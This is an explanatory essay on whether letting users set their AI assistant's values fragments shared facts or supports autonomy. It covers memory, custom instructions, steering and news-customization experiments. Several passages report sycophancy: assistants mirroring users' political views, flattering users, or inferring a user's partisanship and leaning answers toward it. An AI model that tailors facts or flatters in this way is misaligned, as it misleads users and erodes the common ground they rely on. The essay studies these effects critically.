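# What happens to society when millions of people set their own AI's values

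## The question and how it can be broken into parts

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a consumer product that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to write answers in ordinary language. Users can give an assistant standing instructions or pick a persona, which is explicit configuration. Many assistants also adapt automatically to information saved from earlier conversations, which is inferred configuration because the user never chose it. A person who has changed nothing gets the default. Both kinds of configuration can affect the values and political assumptions behind an answer, as well as its tone and length.

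Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University used the accounts of 160 American users to ask ChatGPT political questions, including "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes this work. Two assistants could receive that same question, one with the stored note "The user identifies as a Republican" and the other with the same note but "Democrat" in place of "Republican". *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used exactly these notes and gave the system no instruction about what to do with them. It is an audit, a systematic test that puts the same questions to an assistant under different user identities or settings.

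Suppose the Republican's assistant opens with customs revenue and new factories, and the Democrat's with prices in the shops. Both answers may be entirely true, and the two users could still compare them and agree on what happened. Now suppose one assistant says that foreign exporters bore the cost, and the other says that American importers did. The users would then disagree about the facts, and neither would have any reason to suspect it. The Princeton study's results were much closer to the first case. With memory on, answers leaned slightly toward the user's party, mostly through emphasis, and the sources hardly differed.

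People who worry about assistants with user-chosen values argue that if millions of people each get answers based on their own values, a society will lose the common ground on which it settles disagreements (the fragmentation claim). People who welcome these assistants argue that they free users from values that a few companies would otherwise choose for everyone (the autonomy claim). Both or neither of these claims could be true.

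### What could break, and what could be gained

Shared epistemics are the facts, sources and ways of checking claims that people still hold in common when they disagree. For example, a free trader and a protectionist might both accept the government's import figures but argue about which policy they justify. Fragmentation is the loss of that common ground, so that groups disagree about what is true as well as what to do. If the protectionist's AI assistant starts treating the import figures as rigged while the free trader's still relies on them, an argument over trade policy becomes an argument over whether imports fell at all.

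The difference matters when judging a shift in an assistant's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats abortion and Catalan independence as contested questions without widely accepted answers, and sets a neutral target of 4 to 6 on a 0-to-10 stance scale. On climate change, it divides users by whether they accept the scientific evidence. An assistant that drifts toward its user's view on abortion law may widen a disagreement over values, while the same drift on climate evidence weakens shared epistemics.

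Polarization is a separate issue, and researchers measure two forms of it. Ideological polarization is growing distance between groups' positions on issues, such as Republicans moving toward higher tariffs and Democrats toward lower ones. Affective polarization is growing dislike of the other side, which surveys often record on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If Democrats' rating of Republicans falls from 40 to 25 over ten years, affective polarization has risen, even if nobody has changed their mind about tariffs. Two parties can also move apart on policy while trusting the same statistics. A study that finds no change in thermometer ratings therefore doesn't show whether people still accept the same facts, and much of the available evidence measures only one of these things.

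Autonomy means forming beliefs and acting on values that one would endorse on reflection. A vegetarian who tells an assistant to leave meat out of meal plans is exercising autonomy if they would give the same instruction after hearing the best case for eating meat. Liking an assistant's answers is not enough for autonomy. If a man's assistant adopts a partisan slant because he mentioned his job in passing, he may like every answer and still hold opinions he would reject if he knew how he had formed them.

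### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The worry is older than language models, and it began as a hope. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and compose a personal summary. He called it the Daily Me, a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", according to an excerpt in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. He thought readers might pay far more for ten well-chosen pages of the *Boston Globe* than for a hundred, though on Sunday afternoons they might prefer the Daily Us, with its crossword and its stories on things they had never known they cared about. Readers would control the newspaper's settings, including one that another excerpt in the database describes as a slider that moves "both literally and politically from left to right".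 Because the slider would change the editorial tone of the news as well as its selection, Negroponte's newspaper is closer to a configurable assistant than to the social media feeds that arrived in between.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the Daily Me as a warning in his book *Republic.com*. In *Democracy and the Internet*, a short version of the argument, Sunstein (2001) asked readers to imagine having complete control over what they see, so that they could shut out any topic or point of view with a click. He thought people would no longer run into material they had not chosen, as they do when they leaf through a city paper or walk down a public street. They would also have fewer common experiences, such as the lead story on the evening news, and would find it harder to see strangers as fellow citizens with shared problems.

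Sunstein then added a mechanism, group polarization, in which like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This happens partly because the group produces many arguments for its own side and few against it, and partly because members adjust their opinions to win the others' approval. In the book he feared that "diverse groups will tend to polarize in a way that can breed extremism", a sentence that Nieman Reports quotes. Only the first cause carries over easily to assistants. An assistant that mainly supplies one side's reasons narrows the pool of arguments, but a user talking to it privately has no group whose approval they need, at least until they repeat the arguments to friends. Sunstein also conceded that a more extreme position may be the better one, citing the antislavery and civil rights movements.

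His critics thought he had put too much weight on the media. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, called the concern exaggerated rather than misplaced. He agreed that choosing one's own media is a mixed blessing, but replied that people also get common experience from everyday life, and that this kind was not shrinking and might even be growing.

Negroponte and Sunstein mostly had in mind readers who choose their own filters. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, described filters that nobody had asked for. He defined the filter bubble to The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which each site builds for each visitor through personalization. In Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, he recounted his best-known evidence, a small test in which he had two friends search Google for "Egypt" during the Egyptian uprising. One got results full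 of the protests, while the other got travel sites and nothing about the protests in the top ten links. Pariser concluded that people were becoming able to live online with their own facts, and that they could not see it happening.

Two friends' screenshots can show that personalization gives people different results, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens across a society. In June 2011, the journalist Jacob Weisberg tried a similar comparison with five associates of differing politics, using searches such as "Obamacare". Their results differed only in minor ways, which did not appear to follow ideology. Much larger experiments on feeds came later and are a separate subject.

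Assistants revive the prediction in a stronger form, because they write each answer themselves, whereas a search engine only ranked pages that other people could also read. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predicted that "each of us will be in our own private filter bubble". Their example is a football fan who reads articles that a model has written for him alone, and whose picture of the sport no longer matches anyone else's, even among fans of the same team. They argued that if the same thing happened in politics, society would lose the shared understanding it needs to make collective decisions. Their article describes a scenario and offers no measurements. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, also warned of a "filter bubble of one", but added a more modest version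 that is harder to dismiss, in which marginal effects could add up across a great many users even if the extremes never arrive.

### OpenAI's plan and the case for autonomy

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI committed to letting users customize it. Users had been sharing answers that they considered politically biased or offensive, and *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) was the company's response. It promised a better default and more public input into the rules. Under the heading "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds", it also said that ChatGPT should be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society", even where this meant answers that other people, including OpenAI's own staff, would strongly disagree with.

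In the same passage, OpenAI warned that taking customization to the extreme could enable malicious uses and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI therefore thought there would always be some bounds on customization, and that it should not set all of them alone because its charter obliges it to "avoid undue concentration of power".

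This reasoning supports more than one remedy. If the problem is that one company picks the values, users could each pick their own, or the public could have a say in values that stay the same for everyone. OpenAI has also pursued the public route. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, after which the company changed its written rules in some places where respondents disagreed with them. Anyone who defends individual configuration because companies have too much power needs to explain why a publicly shaped default would not solve the problem.

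One answer is that no common default can suit people who differ. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, starts from how companies train assistants. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns from their pooled preferences. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like answers with caveats, the model learns to be direct, which the 40 percent did not want. The raters are also disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated. Gârbacea concludes that personalization respects people's freedom to define their own values, whereas pooling imposes dominant norms on them, but grants that personalization brings risks of filter bubbles and manipulation. Many of the paper's examples concern style, such as formality or the amount of detail, which does not affect the facts people share. But the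 paper also includes political ideology, where the argument needs to be stronger.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, likewise object to a "centrally determined norm". As an alternative, they took value profiles from a questionnaire that 959 Americans had answered, picked 152 very different ones, and had a model weigh each request for advice by the two values that mattered most to that person and that problem. The answers fitted the profiles better than when the model knew only a person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The system left purely factual requests alone, so in principle a designer can tailor advice without tailoring facts. There also seems to be a real need for such a system, since a quarter of requests for personal advice in a sample of actual chatbot conversations involved a conflict between values. But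 a good match with a questionnaire doesn't establish autonomy, because it doesn't show whether the people behind the profiles would reason more freely with such an assistant or only feel more comfortable.

### The chain behind the fragmentation claim

For configuration to do harm on a large scale, four things have to hold together.

1. People configure. Enough users choose settings that change the values behind their answers, or leave on features that infer those values.
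2. Answers change. The settings alter what the assistant tells people about contested matters, and not just its manners.
3. Beliefs change. Users come to think differently because of the altered answers.
4. The changes pull groups apart faster than other forces pull them together.

A little arithmetic shows how the links depend on one another. Let p be the share of each party's supporters whose assistants lean their way, a the size of the lean, and b the part of it that passes into their opinions. Each party then moves by p × a × b on average, and the gap between two parties changes by

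2 × p × a × b − c,

where c is whatever narrows the gap over the same period. The Princeton audit supplies a rough value for a. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. (A standard deviation, or SD, is a measure of spread that lets researchers compare effects on different scales.) The other values here are invented for illustration. If half of each party's supporters had such assistants and a tenth of the lean passed into their opinions, each party would move by 0.005 SD and the gap would grow by 0.01 SD, before subtracting c. Doubling any one factor doubles the push. If any factor is zero, nothing is left of it.

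So the fragmentation claim is weaker if any one link fails. But small effects alone do not disprove it. An assistant may remember a user's slightly changed opinions and lean further in that direction in its next answer, which is one way Joshi's marginal effects could accumulate. A small average change can also hide a small group whose opinions change a lot.

One part of Sunstein's argument does not depend on the chain. If no two people read the same account of an event, they lose a common reference point even if their opinions do not change. Evidence that beliefs have not changed would therefore not rule out that loss.

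The comparison with other forces gets the least attention in most warnings. Everyday life, as Schudson describes it, may pull people together. Assistants may do so too, since very large numbers of people now ask the same few models their questions. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbots might repair a shared reality that the internet had fractured. The effect of configuration also depends heavily on what it replaces. A slightly slanted assistant may divide people who would otherwise have used its default, but bring together people who would otherwise have got their news from a partisan channel.

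### Why autonomy needs its own test

Even if a step in the chain fails, that does not establish the autonomy claim. If hardly anyone changes a setting, customization will neither fragment society nor free many people from company defaults. If the settings don't change the answers, users only appear to have control. If people's beliefs do change, they may end up with more autonomy or less.

Research has to test the relation between the person and the setting. Pariser distinguished a short-term self that clicks on gossip from a longer-term self that wants to be informed, and an assistant that learns from what pleases its user may serve the first to the detriment of the second. Inferred configuration raises a further difficulty. Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State on "perspective sycophancy", in which chatbots mirror a user's values or political beliefs. It also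 reports that users have less control over what an assistant stores about them than companies have promised.

A woman might set her assistant to answer from a libertarian outlook. Her choice is more autonomous if she knows the setting is on, has some idea of what it leaves out, and would keep it after comparing its answers with the default ones. If the assistant had instead guessed that outlook from a mention of her employer, it could give her the same answers without her having chosen the outlook.

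## Listing the settings and how each one works

Anyone deciding how far users may configure an assistant first needs a list of what they can already configure, and the settings menu shows only part of it. Here, a setting means any input through which information about the user affects the assistant's answers. Some settings are text boxes, some are notes the software writes without being asked, and some are strings of numbers that users never see.

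A researcher can build the list by taking one assistant and noting what could differ between two people's accounts. For each item, the researcher records who puts the information there, where the user can see it, how to remove it and which answers it can affect. The researcher then changes one item at a time and asks the same question again in a new conversation. The conversation has to be new because changes to ChatGPT's written instructions affect only future conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*.

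### One formula for every setting

A language model writes an answer in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get many different answers, some much more probable than others. The usual notation is p(y|x), the probability of answer y given question x. (Here p is a probability and no longer the share of users in the earlier arithmetic.) A default assistant draws its answer from p(y|x), and a configured one draws from

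p(y|x,u),

where u is whatever the user has set or the assistant has stored about them.

Answers drawn from p(y|x) already vary, so a single pair of differing replies doesn't show that a setting had an effect. A tester has to repeat the question many times under each setting. The tester also can't assume that u affects a particular answer just because it is stored in the account. If a user's favorite color is in memory, p(y|x,u) and p(y|x) should be the same for a question about tariffs.

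Depending on the mechanism, u can be part of the text the model reads, part of the model itself, or an adjustment to the model's internal calculations as it writes.

### Written instructions and ready-made personas

Most consumer products apply a user's settings as text. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployed systems typically personalize by adding information about the user to the system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places ahead of the conversation. When someone saves the instruction "I'm a vegetarian, keep answers short", the software inserts it into later conversations. The model processes the company's instructions, the user's sentence and the question as one text. The model itself stays the same, so deleting the sentence restores the default.

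In January 2025, ChatGPT's settings form had fields for the user's name and occupation, the traits they wanted (such as "witty") and any rules to follow. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) acknowledged that one person's version might respond very differently from another's, and called this "very much by design". Users can type any instruction into a free-text box, from "use metric units" to "answer as a Catholic", although company rules limit what the assistant will do with it.

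A persona is in effect an instruction the company wrote in advance. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* lists eight for ChatGPT: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. These settings can conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory asking for serious replies may override a persona's visible style. Testing each setting alone can therefore miss how they behave together.

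According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, OpenAI says the tone controls affect style and not capabilities. That is plausible for the emoji setting but less obvious for the Cynical setting, since a cynical account of a politician's promise would probably differ from a friendly one in more than wording.

### Memory built from past conversations

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two switches. One lets ChatGPT use saved memories, which are short notes about the user, and the other lets it draw on past chats more generally. In rough outline, when the user mentions something, the model calls an internal tool that writes a note, and the software adds the note to the text the model reads in later conversations. For chat history, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from old conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI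 Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026.

ChatGPT's saved memories are mostly inferred configuration, although OpenAI's page on the two switches defines them as details that users have "explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it. Only 4 percent of the memories followed a message with a recognizable request such as "remember" or "note that". The search for such phrases may have missed some requests, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. The researchers classified 52 percent of the memories as containing something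 psychological, such as a goal, a belief or a fear of failure in career decisions.

Some people use saved memories deliberately. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user calls them "a lightweight configuration layer" and complains that an automatic summary has disrupted it.

An assistant can also save details to memory from text the user didn't write. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, created fictional people with 83 personal attributes and had them chat with five assistants. ChatGPT did not store political orientation when the details came up in ordinary conversation, but it did when the same details appeared in pasted text containing a cue such as "remember", which a forwarded email might include.

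### One question, configured twice

Suppose two people ask, "Would a carbon tax be good for the country?" The answer depends partly on facts (what would happen to fuel prices and emissions) and partly on values (whether the result is worth the cost). The following cases are invented, but each step uses a mechanism described above.

The first person has written, "I'm a libertarian. Judge policies by how much freedom they leave people." The software puts this ahead of the question, so the model will now most likely compare the tax with regulation and discuss who gets to spend the revenue. The user knows why the answer focuses on these points, and can delete the instruction and ask again. The instruction should not change the model's estimate of how the tax would affect fuel prices.

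The second person has never mentioned politics. Over several months she has asked for help with a letter about a heating bill, a delivery schedule for her diesel vans and a reading for a church service, and her assistant has stored a note on each. When she asks about the tax, the software gives the model these notes, and the answer opens with the cost of diesel. That could be useful, because the tax would affect her business. But the model may be treating the vans and the church as signs that she is a conservative, and she can't tell which from one answer. She could check by asking about something unrelated to the notes, such as gun control, with memory on and then off. If the answer is more conservative with memory on, the assistant has inferred her politics from the notes.

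*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action? (2025)* similarly gave ChatGPT details about personas through memory or custom instructions, without stating their politics, and compared the replies. This shows that the AI can also infer settings from what a user writes in the text box, for instance when they type only "I'm a farmer".

### Changing the model or its internal calculations

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company could fine-tune a separate version for each outlook, or keep one shared model and add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group or person.

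The best test with human participants uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues, who built the dataset, used these ratings to fine-tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. One version learned from everyone's ratings together. Another also learned ten artificial "words" for each participant, which were strings of numbers that the software placed before the question. Training made the answers that participant had preferred more probable and the ones they had rejected less probable.

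Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned and chatted with four models without knowing which was which. They picked the first answer from the individually tuned model in 31.8 percent of trials, from the jointly tuned model in 28.5 percent, from the untuned model in 22.0 percent, and from the model prompted with a written profile of them in 17.7 percent. Most of the gain from tuning came from learning what people in general like. The profile model came last partly because it wrote shorter answers, and all four models were much weaker than current assistants, so the result is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT's memory works. Fine-tuning also made answers more sycophantic, by half a point on a 10-point scale.

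Steering leaves the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for answers that people preferred and for answers they rejected, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v. While the model writes, they add some of it to the activations h:

h′ = h + α × v,

where α sets the strength. With α at zero, the default returns. To tailor the model to a user, they can mix several directions in proportions that fit that person.

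Diaconescu (2026) tried this on PRISM with Llama-3.1-8B in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. She or he steered only toxicity, using a different mix of four directions (toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats) for each user. One version based the mix on the kinds of answers the user had rated poorly. The test measured how often, across 197 records, steering raised the probability of the user's preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, where chance is 50 percent. The best individual version reached 59.9 percent, and a single direction shared by all users reached 54.3 percent. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, the individual version beat chance, but its lead over the shared direction could be luck. The 59.9 percent was also the best result among several steering strengths.

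How much steering reduces fluency depends on its strength. Diaconescu measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. With the shared direction, perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a strength of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, where the answers broke down into repeated strings. The individual mixes kept perplexity at about 6.5 to 7 at moderate strengths, below the unsteered model's 8.8. But the thesis gives no perplexity at the strength that produced the 59.9 percent, so the fluency of those answers is unknown.

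In one of its examples, an adjustment aimed at toxicity also changed the model's answer to a factual question, "Why are there religious wars?" The unsteered model wrote about threats between groups, but with the shared direction added, it wrote about political and economic causes.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) steers a model toward values themselves. The system turns a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a second network converts those into a steering direction for that person. On British and American answers to the World Values Survey, using about eight of the 131 questions gave 94 percent of the improvement from using them all. It predicted people's other answers 2.6 percentage points more accurately than a model with all their answers in its prompt, though on contested questions the two were about equal.

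Its profiles were also much harder to notice from the text alone. Models given a person's beliefs in the prompt recited them in 77.6 percent of the opinions they wrote on a second survey's questions, using phrases like "everything happens for a reason". A version of VISTA that used learned artificial words did so in 0.9 percent. Xu and colleagues think personalization should not apply to factual or safety-relevant content. Their steering acts on every piece of text the model processes, so a product would need a separate mechanism to enforce that limit.

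### How well assistants infer values

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports the most direct test. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, chatted casually for a month with a chatbot that behaved like a friend, each sending about 159 messages. A model then filled in a 57-item values questionnaire as it predicted each person would, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own. The correlation across values was about 0.58. On a 6-point scale, 30.1 percent of the ratings matched exactly and 63.6 percent were within one point. If both sets of ratings were random, about 17 percent would match and 44 percent would be within one point, so the model's predictions were better than chance but far from reliable.

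The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued independence of thought and action, and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. It often assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading its reasoning, he half agreed: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." So a wrong inference can distort an answer, and a fluent explanation may also persuade the user that the inference was right.

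Political identity is easier to infer when people state opinions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users gave their views on a single issue, and the assistants treated those views as signs of a wider political identity. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations (2026)* used forum posts, where people often argue more openly than they would when asking for help with a spreadsheet. Models vary in how they respond when they have little evidence of a user's politics. In one sample reply from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs (2025)*, a model declined to guess because no political topic had come up. In another, a model gave a description few people would reject, calling the user pragmatic and evidence-based.

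PRISM-X participants also rated methods that infer their preferences as less acceptable than methods that use their explicit judgments, at 52.5 versus 74.2 out of 100.

### What the products offer at the end of 2026

ChatGPT has custom instructions, preset personalities, tone controls and both kinds of memory. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) presents instructions and memory as the two simple ways to adapt it. Long-term memory is now standard in other AI products too. Jarin and colleagues list it in Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok, Mistral's assistant and the companion app Replika, and report that it is on by default in all except Mistral's.

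In June and July 2026, the researchers compared what five products showed users with what the products had kept. After ordinary conversations, they checked the memory list, asked about each attribute separately, and later deleted everything and asked again.

| Assistant | Attributes in the visible memory list | Attributes recovered by specific questions | Leakage rate for specific questions after deletion |
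|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |

Copilot's rate before deletion was 24.8 percent, so deletion made almost no difference. Some of the leakage may have been temporary. OpenAI says deletions can take time to spread through ChatGPT, and that users must remove a detail from every place that holds it, including saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, files and connected apps. The study used only two fictional people, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gap between what users see and what the products keep. An inventory should therefore include asking the assistant about specific details as well as reading its memory list.

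Some companies build a particular outlook into an AI and make it the selling point. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, is the best-known political example. Vivek (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that Arya, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek handled political questions very differently, and that some had clearer partisan slants than others. A church could make a religious counterpart by putting its catechism into the system prompt of a licensed model. Such a product needs no u in the formula, because the outlook is already in its p(y|x). Its users make one explicit choice when they pick the app, and then all get the same default.

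The table below lists all the settings. The last column describes what each mechanism can affect, which is often more than it changes in practice.

| Setting | Visibility to the user | Reversibility | Reach into factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | High: the user wrote the text | Easy, from the next conversation | Any topic, within company rules |
| Preset personas and tone controls | The label is visible, but its full effect is not | Easy | None intended, but tone can affect framing |
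| Saved memories | Partial: the list can omit what the assistant keeps | Uncertain: details can survive deletion | Any answer for which the software supplies the note |
| Chat history | Low: the user sees at most a summary | A switch turns it off, but removing one detail means finding every source | Any answer, including on topics the user never linked to it |
| Fine-tuned version or adapter | Low: a label at most, since nobody can read the weights | Easy if the company also offers the original model | Every answer |
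| Steering of activations | Very low: it leaves few traces in the text | Immediate at zero strength, if the user has the control | Every answer, unless a separate check switches it off |
| Chatbot sold with an outlook | High for the brand, low for its instructions | The user has to change products | Every answer |

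## Estimating how many people will change the settings, and to what

The social effect of the settings in the table above depends on how many people change them and what they choose. If a tenth of Democrats and a tenth of Republicans set their assistants to their own party's outlook, the two groups will get accounts of events that differ more than before. If the same people all ask for plain facts, the accounts may become more alike.

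The earlier arithmetic put both things into one number, p, the share of each party's supporters whose assistants lean their way. For settings that users choose themselves, p is the product of two factors:

p = t × d,

where t is take-up, the share of users who change a setting and keep it changed, and d is the share of those users who choose their own side's outlook. If 20 percent of users customize an assistant and a quarter of them pick their own side, p is 5 percent. The earlier example assumed 50 percent.

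### Wishes, clicks and deliberate choices

Researchers can ask people what they want, watch what they click on, or offer them a labeled choice and see what they keep using. These methods can give opposite answers. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of news, describes headline experiments in which each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. A company that learned from clicks might conclude that readers want gloomier news. But when readers of one news app could select a gloomier version of every story, they spent only 2 percent of their time using it.

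Surveys have a different weakness, because people's stated priorities are often too general to predict what they will like. Participants in PRISM, the dataset of rated AI answers, first scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed seven of these scores for 1,396 participants. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual accuracy 88.7. Reflecting the user's own values or culture averaged lowest, at 54.2, but its scores also varied the most. So average demand for an assistant with one's own values is modest, but some people want one very much.

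Chen and colleagues then compared these priorities with the participants' ratings of 29,347 answers. People who cared more about a quality did not reliably rate answers higher when the wording seemed to have more of it, but they did favor models that other participants considered strong on it. Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature measured, although the survey had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

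PRISM also asked people to imagine instructing an AI and to describe in their own words how it should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats the replies as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by whatever people had recently seen in the media, rather than considered views. People answer nearly the same question when they fill in an assistant's custom instructions box, so their first entries may be no more considered.

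### The TailorMadeTimes experiment

The most direct evidence on which outlook people choose comes from *News Customization with AI*, for which Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a news app called TailorMadeTimes. The app used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to rewrite each Associated Press story in several versions. Users could move sliders to make every article more entertaining, simpler, more positive or more negative. Some could also choose a liberal or conservative version, and others a "Facts Only" version, which removed opinion. Users could change only one setting at a time, and their choice did not affect which stories they saw.

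In a story about the Trump administration's cuts to government, the conservative version had Republican lawmakers expressing "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms, while the liberal version emphasized criticism that the plan went too far. An automated check found that about 96 percent of the core facts matched between the standard article and the rewrites. When people compared a political version with the standard one without knowing which was which, about 70 percent correctly identified the slanted article. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the slant was noticeable but fairly mild.

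The first experiment, in December 2024, measured demand for the app. The researchers told 5,005 Americans about it, either with or without its customization feature, and did not pay them to download it. Customization raised the share who downloaded it from 6.8 to 9.6 percent, a relative increase of about 40 percent but fewer than three extra people in every hundred. The share was nearly the same whether the app offered political versions (9.4 percent) or Facts Only (9.7 percent). Those who downloaded the app used it for about two minutes on the first day, and usage then dropped quickly.

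The main experiment had 3,478 participants, who received a small bonus for installing the news app. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the app. Participants learned what their version could do only after logging in, so the offer of sliders could not affect who joined. About 1,500 people got the sliders. The rest read one fixed version of every article and did not know that other versions existed. For the first ten days, participants earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, but nothing for using the sliders. The experiment then continued for another ten days without this payment. Participants took a survey after each ten-day period.

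During the paid period, Democrats who could choose a political version spent 24 percent of their time in the liberal one, and Republicans spent 25 percent of theirs in the conservative one. Hardly anyone used the sliders to read the other side's version. Users overall spent 37 percent of their time in the default, standard version. Non-voters spent 8 percent of their time in the political versions, compared with 27 percent for voters, and preferred entertaining or simpler articles. An average over all users can therefore understate how much slanted news reaches voters.

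Participants who had the option of Facts Only spent 46 percent of their time in that version and 18 percent in the default. Facts Only was the most popular choice among both Democrats and Republicans. Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people prefer less opinionated news, and that many read partisan news because they trust it more, not because they want the slant.

That conclusion is plausible, but no participant could choose between Facts Only and a version slanted toward their own side, because the study offered the two options to separate groups. A Democrat who picked Facts Only might have picked the liberal version if it had been offered. The label is also flattering, since most people think they want only facts. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people tend to see statements from their own side as more factual, even when the statements are opinions. Someone who asks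 an assistant for "just the facts" might therefore be satisfied with a slanted answer.

Shares of time also differ from shares of people. The Democrats' 24 percent could mean that about a quarter of them always read the liberal version, or that all of them read it about a quarter of the time. Most participants soon stopped experimenting and kept to one setting, which suggests that the first reading is closer to the truth.

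Customization made people more satisfied with the news, by 0.19 SD with Facts Only and 0.09 SD with the political versions. It had no detectable effect on polarization or knowledge. The researchers measured dislike of the other party with a feeling thermometer and a hypothetical donation, ideological polarization with questions on five issues, and knowledge with a 15-question quiz. The polarization estimates were close to zero and fairly precise. Chopra and colleagues find this unsurprising because the app reported the same events to everyone. They add that other experiments, including some that changed how much news people consumed or how closely it matched their politics, have mostly found small effects too.

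This result is weaker evidence about assistants, which can vary the facts they include as well as the wording. The exposure was also very small. Participants used the app for about four minutes a day, and a typical partisan spent about a quarter of that time, or one minute, in the slanted version.

### How defaults and menus influence the choice

Most users of an assistant will never see a "Tailor" button with a row of labeled sliders. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) tested how much such a prompt matters. They recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users, recorded which news pages each one followed, and asked what mix of political slant and reliability each would ideally have. On average, people followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they wanted. The difference in slant was about as large as that between MSNBC and *The New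 York Times*.

Many had never really chosen the news pages they followed. Only 28 percent said they usually searched for a page before following it, while the others followed pages that someone had shared or Facebook had recommended. Seventy percent could not remember the last news page they had followed. Of those who said they could, only 8 percent named it correctly.

The researchers then showed one randomly chosen group a menu of 12 news pages that the person did not follow and up to 12 that they did, with a button to follow or unfollow each. Although nobody encouraged them to make changes, 71 percent did. By the end of the experiment, this group had added an average of 1.90 pages. Another group received information about the reliability of news pages but no menu, and added an average of only 0.09. People thus added about 20 times as many pages when they were given an easy chance to choose.

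The menu also moved people away from their own political side. Across the three groups that received it, with or without extra information, the average slant of the pages people followed fell by 0.24 SD, and the share of pages from the opposing side more than tripled. Both changes were still present four weeks later. But the researchers had chosen outlets from across the political spectrum for the menu and left out unreliable ones. Only 6.3 percent of the people who saw the menu without extra information added a news outlet that was not on it. People did not pick at random, and they moved closer to the mix they had said they wanted, but a menu of only partisan outlets would probably have produced a different result.

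TailorMadeTimes shows that a default can be strong, but is weaker when people can see an alternative they prefer. After the daily payments ended, people with a fixed version spent similar amounts of time in the app whichever version they had, and the negative version was nearly as popular as the standard one. Yet readers with sliders almost never chose negative news, so people will evidently read a version they would reject if asked. But the standard version's share was only half as large where Facts Only was also available.

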